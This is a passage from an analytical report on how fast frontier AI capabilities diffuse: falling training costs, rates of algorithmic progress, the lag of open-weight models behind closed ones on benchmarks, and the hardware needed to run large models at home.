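| GPT-2 | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (2026) | 7 | 2.5 |
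| GPT-4 | up to $100 million (2023) | $5.6–8.4 million (late 2024) | 1¾ | 4.1–5.2 |

ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs on which researchers test image classifiers. Separate estimates of progress in hardware and algorithms, both from Pilz and colleagues, provide a check on the ImageNet row. Every nine months, better algorithms halved the compute needed, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Better hardware reduced the cost by a further factor of 1.4 a year. Together these predict a 160-fold fall in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

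That agreement is partly luck, because such estimates depend on the test and the score chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. An early model can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so later methods seem to add little. A hard score might take an early model almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms. An earlier study measured how much compute newer classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012, and found that the amount halved only every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 2.5 for the same kind of task.

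The GPT-3 figure comes from Mosaic, a company that sold training services and so had a reason to make training look cheap. Hardware explains part of the fall in GPT-3's cost. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and renting H100s for that many operations in 2025 would have cost around $550,000. So the price of the same computation fell about eightfold in five years, or 1.5-fold a year.

Karpathy's costs for GPT-2 fit the formula worst. At r = 4.2, a $73 budget should have been enough after 4.4 years, but Karpathy reported it after seven. Someone might have managed it earlier without publishing, so the implied r of 2.5 is a minimum. Still, GPT-2 is the only language model in the table whose training cost is tracked down to a hobbyist's budget, and it suggests that costs fall more slowly at small budgets.

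The GPT-4 row uses DeepSeek-V3 as the later model and assumes it was at least as good as the original GPT-4. Comparing models from different developers can mislead. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 appeared about five months later, was at least as good, and took an eleventh of the chip time. If that were a trend, the chip time needed would be falling more than 300-fold a year. Most of the difference must come from the two teams' choices and skill, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast methods in general are improving.

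### How fast do algorithms improve?

The usual statistical approach starts from a formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data (this B is not the budget). In this model, progress makes each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so if both count for 1.7 times as much after a year, a developer needs about a third of the compute to reach the same loss.

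The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, attributes this estimate to Ho and colleagues (2024), whose data cover 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two similar figures, a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models.

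The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because one of the three is a guess and another uses prices. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be better training data.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, and trained models on combinations of the two. Because the training text varied, they could not compare the models by loss and used ten fairly easy tests instead. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs less than $20 on rented chips, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The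 two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

Multiplying that by a hardware factor of 1.26 to 1.4 gives an r of 2.4 to 2.7, a range that includes the 2.5 from GPT-2. Two different methods therefore agree about small language models. Patel and Han think better data may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. They also argue that the main value of newer designs was to make very large runs possible, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

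MIRI's own estimate is far higher. MIRI drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their ability, and concluded that the compute required for a given ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues looked mainly at pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, while MIRI includes post-training, which later teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems. MIRI also measures the compute needed to match an ability that another developer has already shown, which a follower can reduce by copying published methods or training on a stronger model's answers.

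Some of the apparent gain may not be real. Newer models' training data is more likely to include test questions, and developers tune the models to well-known tests. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which moves part of the required compute from training to use.

The price of an old frontier model gives a rough check on MIRI's rates. Suppose GPT-4's performance cost $100 million in March 2023, and that algorithms then improved 60-fold a year and hardware 1.26-fold. By January 2026 it would have cost about $500. At that time Karpathy matched GPT-2's performance for $73, and GPT-2 struggled to stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. It seems very unlikely that seven times as much would have bought GPT-4's performance. If algorithms had improved 16-fold a year, the price would have been about $20,000, which is still doubtful. The rates may describe skilled teams working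 close behind the frontier, but they probably don't extend to budgets thousands of times smaller.

Developers' private figures may also be too high. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies and guesses how the companies calculate them. As an invented example, suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the gain is about threefold. If the company instead tests the new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold. Measuring the gain on the larger run can therefore inflate it.

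To use the lag formula, a follower needs to know how much compute the new methods take to reach the *old* model's performance, which neither calculation quite gives. Where methods help more at larger scale, the gain measured this way will be smaller still.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. It uses the lower hardware factor of 1.26 and a $100 million run.

| Source of the algorithmic estimate | Gain per year | Lag with $10 million | Lag with $1 million | Lag with $1,000 |
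|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 13.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 8.7 years |
| Company rumours | 10 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 4.5 years |
| MIRI, low | 16 | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| MIRI, high | 60 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |

For a well-funded follower with $10 million, the plausible range is perhaps six months to two and a half years. The short end is the right one for estimating how soon a danger could spread, because one very good team is enough to start that spread. For a $1,000 budget, the slower rates have better support.

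### Gains that appear only at large scale

Using a single r for every budget assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, which is often false. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale, and was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute in use in 2017. But changing the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) helped about equally at every size they tried, and so did the refinements made to the transformer since 2017.

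Sanderson and colleagues sort methods by the same property. They measure each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for equal performance. In an early translation test, for example, the best older model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 23. They estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer overall and about 7 for the mixture of experts, which activates only part of a large model for each piece of text. Both methods help mainly in large runs.

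In the study's own experiments on small models, three methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5. Methods whose benefit depends on scale didn't help or made the results worse. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is a typical example of these. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mostly on small models and saw little use for it, but it later became valuable in large ones.

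Josephson estimates that methods dependent on large compute account for perhaps 99% of the gains so far. That figure rests heavily on the transformer and designs derived from it, and the experiments used only small models, held the data fixed and left out post-training. The direction of the result still agrees with Gundlach and colleagues, and with the slow fall in the cost of GPT-2.

The lag formula can allow for this by using a different r for each range of budgets. Suppose costs fall 4.2-fold a year until a $100 million run costs $1 million, and then 2.5-fold a year. The developer with $1 million still waits 3.2 years. The individual with $1,000 waits another ln 1,000 / ln 2.5, or 7.5, years after that, almost eleven years in total instead of eight.

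### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

All these estimates describe the years up to 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI published new evidence about the frontier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

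This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that came next. A fall of 0.022 means the typical probability rose by 2%, and a fall of 0.156 means it rose by 17%.

It would be wrong to multiply r by seven, because a new model's loss depends on compute as well as methods, and dates alone can't separate the two. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in 2026 and applied two years of delayed research and extra compute almost at once. That would explain the faster fall in loss without a lasting acceleration. Averaged over the four years from late 2022, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, only about double the earlier rate. Three or four more models should show whether the acceleration lasts or ends once the backlog is used up.

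The measurement may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The sample was small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models better. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) scores their capability at 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which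 publishes the company's loss curve.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models improve without a change in loss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many tests. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would not show up in loss. Estimates of r from pretraining loss are therefore probably too low for capabilities. The size of the error depends on the cost of post-training, which a follower also has to pay for.

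### Who benefits from secret methods

The formula takes the frontier developer's cost as the follower's starting point, which is right only if both know the same methods. Suppose the leader's secret methods save a factor s in compute. An outsider using public methods would then have to spend s times C on the day the model appears, and the lag becomes

lag = ln(sC/B) / ln r.

At r = 4.2, a threefold secret advantage adds about nine months to the lag, and a tenfold one adds 1.6 years. If a leader improved its methods tenfold a year while public methods improved threefold, and nothing leaked, the lag would grow by more than ten months every year, on top of the effect of rising spending.

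Methods spread even when developers try to keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues think this now happens mainly when employees change companies, and rivals also make the same discoveries independently. Both routes favour other large developers, who can hire experienced staff and afford to test ideas at scale. Universities and small firms depend much more on publication. Some leading developers design their own chips and probably pay less for compute than outside customers, which adds to their advantage.

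Published methods can help the richest developers as well as smaller ones. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to work at larger scales than DeepSeek could afford. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, such innovations have a strong performance effect as well as an access effect. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, has mostly an access effect.

Secrecy can lengthen the lag, but it also keeps government officials from estimating s or r, because they need to know what the leading developers can do. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the loss data gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argues that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. The disclosure is a useful compromise because it reveals the pace of progress but not the methods.

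### Will small models converge on the best?

The "meek models" argument of Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson holds that a long lag may eventually stop mattering. The removable part of a model's loss shrinks as a power of effective compute, which on their assumptions grows about 14-fold a year for the leader and 3.9-fold for a developer with a fixed budget. If the two start level and the power is 0.15, a round figure for illustration, the difference in loss after t years is

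3.9^(−0.15t) − 14^(−0.15t)

as a share of the removable loss at the start. The next table compares this difference with the time that the developer with the fixed budget needs to match the leader's model of each year.

| Year of the leader's model | Difference in loss that year | Training lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 24% | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 11% | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 2% | 18.8 years |

The difference is largest after about three and a half years. Both columns follow from the same assumptions, so the meek models argument doesn't contradict the lag formula. The argument is that being nineteen years behind will matter little because the older model will be almost as good.

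Some evidence supports this. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, notes that users would need to read more and more text to tell two such models apart. It also cites a leaderboard of commercial models on which models with a fixed running budget have been catching up quickly, though the data are sparse. Pilz and colleagues give examples of tasks with a practical ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further progress has been worth very little.

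The argument is weakest where it infers usefulness from loss. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the later model could do far more, so models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. Reinforcement learning also takes models beyond imitating human text, and the MIT brief says that the argument may not apply to models that learn from synthetic data or from data selected during training. A slight advantage can also decide a contest. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where being slightly faster is enough to win, and the same may be true of attacks on computer networks.

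Recent scores suggest that convergence is not currently happening. By Ivanov's figures, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year while the frontier as a whole gained 16.6, so the open models were falling behind by about three points a year. This is only an indirect test, because their developers' budgets were neither fixed nor equal.

A direct test would be to train the best model possible each year on a fixed budget, such as $1 million including experiments, using only public methods and no outputs from stronger models. The testers would compare each model with that year's frontier on measures with no ceiling, such as the length of the tasks it can complete or its results in head-to-head contests. If the gap shrank for several years, the meek models argument would be right about usefulness as well as loss. If the gap held steady or grew, large spenders would be keeping an advantage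 that matters. Patel and Han's yearly recipes would be a good basis for such a test, but their own runs were too small, and their questions too easy, to settle the question.

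## Measuring when anyone can download and run a frontier capability

Someone who wants a frontier capability rarely has to train a model, because a few well-funded developers publish the weights of theirs. Recent estimates of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier range from about two months to ten, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag. The best of these models usually need data-centre chips, so the lag for home computers has to be measured separately.

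### From a score to a lag

The basic procedure compares two dates:

1. Choose a test or index, and use the same version of it for every model.
2. Note the open-weight model's score, S, and the date D when its developer published the parameters.
3. Find T, the earliest date when a publicly available closed model scored S or more.
4. Subtract. The lag is D − T.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this procedure to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as a statistical estimate of general ability across the company's tests. Kimi scored 337, and Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier,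 which is the lag at release.

On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model. It had taken 64 days to reach the level of a frontier model, and another 29 days had passed since then, so the best model that anyone could download now matched a frontier model that was 93 days old. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mistakenly gives 93 days as the time Kimi took to reach that level.

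The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. If each new open-weight leader arrives 64 days behind the frontier and is replaced after 100 days, the lag climbs from 64 to 164 days before each drop and averages 114. Averaging over all dates therefore gives a longer lag than averaging over release days, even for the same models.

The choice of D matters too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised to release the parameters by 4 November. Using the October date as D would give a lag of 52 days, but Moonshot could still have refused a customer during the twelve days between those dates.

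### What the measurements have found

Several groups have measured the lag for general ability. Epoch AI uses its capabilities index, ECI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) timed how long open models took to match the first models of each new generation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete.

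| Measurement | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | Best open and closed models on ECI |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | The same, day by day |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Dates when open and closed models first passed the same score |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | Estimated ability in five subjects |
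| CAISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months | Estimated overall ability |
| Cloutier and colleagues, 2026 | 4.8–6 months | Time to match the first closed models built for long tasks |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of tasks completed |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | 6–12 months | Models that fit on one gaming card |

Only the last row is about home computers. The others concern models that anyone can download, whatever hardware those models need.

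### Why eight points can be four months or six

Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of the capability gap and the time lag between open and closed models seem inconsistent. On an average day, the best open-weight model was 8 ECI points below the best closed one (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and Epoch AI reports a lag of four months. But the frontier has gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes about 6.4 months.

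The difference comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results. If an open model beats a closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counts the open model as having caught up. For each day, it finds the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than the best open one. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months, close to the figure from the trend.

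Counting small score differences as ties can halve the measured lag. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so the basic procedure gives a lag of five months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the lead until 5 February 2026, scored only 2.6 points higher than Kimi K2.6. If that difference counts as a tie, the lag is about two and a half months.

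Both conventions are reasonable. A regulator should use the four-month figure to estimate when an open model *might* have a frontier capability, and the six-month figure to estimate when one *probably* does.

The rise from 3.5 months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The earlier estimate had a confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI calculated it differently, averaging over score levels instead of days. The lag also varied widely during the period that estimate covers. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and only because a score of 125 was counted as a tie with 126. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model. Raschka, using a different index and not counting ties, puts Llama's lag at 71 days.

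ECI points are also hard to interpret on their own because the units are arbitrary, although Epoch AI designed the scale so that a 10-point gain means the same at any level. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. We can use this to check Mozilla's estimate, which comes from METR's data on task length. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, which is 0.8 of a doubling, or about 4 ECI points. Mozilla reports an ECI gap of 5 points on 1 September. Task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, and 0.8 of that is the 4.4-month lag in the table.

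### Public tests flatter open models

The analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the delay between a closed model passing a set score and an open model passing the same score. The set scores were usually five percentage points apart, which gave about 110 delays. Open models took roughly twice as long to catch up on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones, probably because their developers tune them more closely to well-known public tests or fail to remove the test questions from the training data.

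CAISI found the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on public science questions (90% against 91%) and beat it on a set of public mathematics problems (97% against 92%). It did worse on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 60%), and on puzzles from the mostly private ARC-AGI-2 set (46% against 63%).

There are at least three estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own test results put it level with closed models about two months old. In its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. CAISI estimated eight months, which makes V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5.

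CAISI's figure deserves the most weight because of how the agency produced it. It committed itself to a set of tests before seeing the results. It then combined them with a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together, so a hard task counts as hard whichever models attempted it. On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

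Private tests can also be unfair to open models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the original because of faulty settings. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on cloud chips it controlled, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions. It still found an eight-month lag, so bad hosting can't be the main explanation.

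Private tests also tend to be newer and harder, so secrecy is not the whole explanation. A test on which every model scores above 90% can hardly separate them. On the public science questions, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8, a newer closed model that was well ahead of it on PortBench. An analyst who used only the science test would conclude that there was no lag.

The lag also depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs, and a similar lag for cyber attacks.

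CAISI's comparison also differs from the others because it is between Chinese and American models, and some Chinese models are closed while some American ones are open. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The distinction between Chinese and open-weight models matters little for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, because both were among the best open-weight models when they came out.

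### Which generation of tests to use

Developers improve quickly on whatever tests are popular, so a test is most informative for the models of its own time. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras and use a different set of tests for each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models needed 8.5 months to match the first closed model. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The researchers conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

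That trend rests on only three eras, and it depends on which closed model counts as the start of the third era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, the time open models need to catch up fell by less than a third. The study also measures how soon open models match the *first* model of an era, and by then the frontier has advanced.

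The choice of tests can double the measured lag even when the models are the same. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, which was also 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 did not catch up with o1-preview until its May update, which gives the 8.5-month lag.

Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag show a similar spread. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis scale, and found the model level with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI puts it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

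Even on a single index, the gap between models can change when the index is revised. In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points below the leader. By December, according to EconoTimes, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points. Stronger rivals had come out, but Artificial Analysis had also changed the tests, so the wider gap doesn't show that the lag grew. The procedure therefore requires the same version of the index for every model.

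### Looking backward and forward

All these figures measure the lag backward, as the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. Someone planning a response to a new closed model needs the forward lag, which is how long open models will take to match the new one. Nobody can measure that lag until an open model catches up.

The backward lag is the time since the frontier was at the level open models have reached now. It equals the time open models need to reach today's frontier only if open and closed models improve at the same rate. At Ivanov's rates, the frontier gains 16.6 ECI points a year and the best open-weight models gain 13.3. A gap of 8 points is then a backward lag of 5.8 months (8/16.6 of a year), but open models would need 7.2 months (8/13.3 of a year) to reach today's frontier. Planning with the backward lag would therefore be too cautious by about six weeks.

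Mozilla's data suggest the opposite, because the length of task that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At that rate, open models would cover the remaining 0.8 of a doubling in 3.1 months, so planners relying on the backward-looking figure of 4.4 months would have less time than they expected. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and describes its calculation as simplified.

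Researchers disagree about whether the lag is growing. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that it was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since, whereas Cloutier and colleagues see a steady fall. Raschka gives lags for five releases, which in date order are 71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days and show no clear trend. For planning, it is safest to assume that the next lag could fall anywhere in the recent range.

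### Capabilities that exist before release

Every estimate so far measures the lag from the date the public could use the closed model, but its developer had the capability earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also assume that Mythos, which they treat as the model behind Claude Fable 5, finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out.

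Adding this delay lengthens the lag considerably. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, matched Fable 5 after 175 days. If the assumption about Mythos is right, Ergo appeared 289 days after Anthropic finished training a model of that ability. Some developers never release their strongest models, and Epoch AI can't score a model without enough public test results.

This hidden period helps oversight only if someone outside the company knows about the capability. A government that learns of a capability when training ends has nine months before a model like Ergo appears, while one that learns of it at release has less than six.

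The gap between a model's announcement and its release is another source of error. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so the measured lag behind o3 differs by four months depending on which date the analyst uses.

### How much memory a model needs

A model that anyone can download is not necessarily one that anyone can run. The main obstacle is memory, because a chip works quickly only with parameters that it holds in its own memory. Epoch AI's study of home computers adds up three quantities:

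memory = parameters + cache + overhead

Each 16-bit parameter takes two bytes. Users can shorten parameters to about 4 bits (quantisation), with some loss of quality. Epoch AI assumes that a quantised model takes 0.54 bytes per parameter. The cache stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, and takes about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens (word fragments). Software overhead takes another 2 gigabytes.

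A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs 16 + 7 + 2 = 25 gigabytes of memory. That fits on an RTX 5090, which has 32, but not quite on the older RTX 4090, which has 24. The largest model that fits on the 5090 has about 40 billion parameters.

Long answers reduce that limit. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the cache to about 16 gigabytes. The same 30-billion-parameter model then needs 34 gigabytes and no longer fits, and the limit falls to around 25 billion parameters. Users can compress the cache to recover some of the space.

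A model with a trillion parameters takes up 540 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and the best open-weight models are larger. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts that model's successor in the three-trillion class. The next table gives the cheapest practical hardware for each model size, using 80-gigabyte H100 chips at the 2025 price of $2.50 an hour.

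| Model size | Parameters at 4 bits | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 16 GB | One RTX 5090 | $2,000–2,500 to buy |
| 1 trillion | 540 GB | Eight H100s | $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,510 GB | 24 H100s | $60 an hour, or $43,800 a month |

Running the trillion-parameter model at home would require 19 RTX 5090s. The cards would cost $38,000 at list price and draw about 11 kilowatts, more than ordinary household sockets can supply. A small firm or a university department could afford the hardware, but few individuals would buy it.

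These are minimum figures, because 4-bit parameters can make a model less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit parameters, which take about twice the memory, and checked that this did not noticeably lower its scores. Users who run the model with fewer than 8 bits per parameter can't assume that published scores still apply.

A patient user can manage with less powerful hardware. Most very large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Amazon Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which only 55 billion are active for each token, according to Raschka's list. A workstation with over 600 gigabytes of ordinary memory could hold the whole model. If that memory supplies 100 gigabytes a second, and each token requires reading about 30 gigabytes, the machine produces roughly three tokens a second. An answer of 20,000 tokens would take more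 than an hour and a half. That is too slow for conversation but may be good enough for someone who can leave a task running overnight.

Most people who use the largest open models pay a hosting company by the token. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A customer renting 24 H100s for $60 an hour would have to generate six million tokens every hour to match the output price. An individual therefore has little reason to rent the chips unless they want to remove the model's safeguards or avoid being monitored. A cloud company could still notice or refuse such a customer.

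### The lag on one gaming card

Epoch AI's August 2025 study looked only at open models small enough to run on the best gaming card of their time, which meant up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It fitted one line through the scores of the best small models over time and another through those of frontier models, then measured the average distance between the lines in months.

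| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users comparing two answers | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only measure without fixed questions. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small models to particular tests, and it suggests that the lag for everyday use was closer to a year. However, the LM Arena lag was shrinking, because home models were gaining 125 points a year while frontier models were gaining 80.

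The study may understate the lag because it assumed 4-bit parameters when determining which models fit on one card, but took their scores from published tests that may have used more bits per parameter. It may also overstate the lag for users willing to accept slower output, because it excluded models that need the computer's ordinary memory as well as the card's.

Later figures allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, would fit on an RTX 5090 by Epoch AI's formula. It scored 144.9 on ECI in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, so by these scores the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. Qwen's score is uncertain, with a plausible range from 141.0 to 151.4, which would put the lag anywhere from more than a year to about three months.

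For September 2026, the gap is available only in capability points, not in months. Mozilla reports that the best open model trailed the leading closed model by three points on the Intelligence Index, the best one that fits on a single server by ten, and the best one for a single graphics chip by 23. Converting the 23-point gap to months would require knowing when the top score was 23 points lower. But the gap for a single chip is far larger than the gap for open models in general, so a home user can infer very little from a lag of two or three months for the largest open models.

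A forecast from within the industry also suggests a longer lag. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, around the end of 2027. If GLM-5.2 is level with GPT-5.2, as CAISI found, home users would reach the December 2025 frontier about two years late. The forecast is one person's guess, but Osman runs a company that promotes local AI and so has no obvious reason to be pessimistic.

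Local models are already good enough for most everyday questions. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Tunguz reports a study in which the best local model equalled or beat a frontier model on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. Queries that require a dangerous capability are more likely to be among the remaining 29%, at least when the capability first appears, so the 71.3% figure is a poor guide to risk.

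On this evidence, an analyst in late 2026 should assume that a frontier capability takes about a year to reach models that run on a single gaming card, with a plausible range from six months to two years. A new study using Epoch AI's 2025 method would narrow that range considerably.

### Why the running lag is months and the training lag is years

People who download a model can run it without paying to train it. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which would cost roughly $10 million at the chip prices used above. The running lag therefore depends mainly on how quickly the best-funded open developers can match frontier capabilities, and on whether they publish their models.

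Those developers have followed faster than the training formula predicts. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an 11-fold reduction takes 16 months, but Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 in less than six. Tuning to public tests may explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from skill and copying what the leaders have already shown to work.

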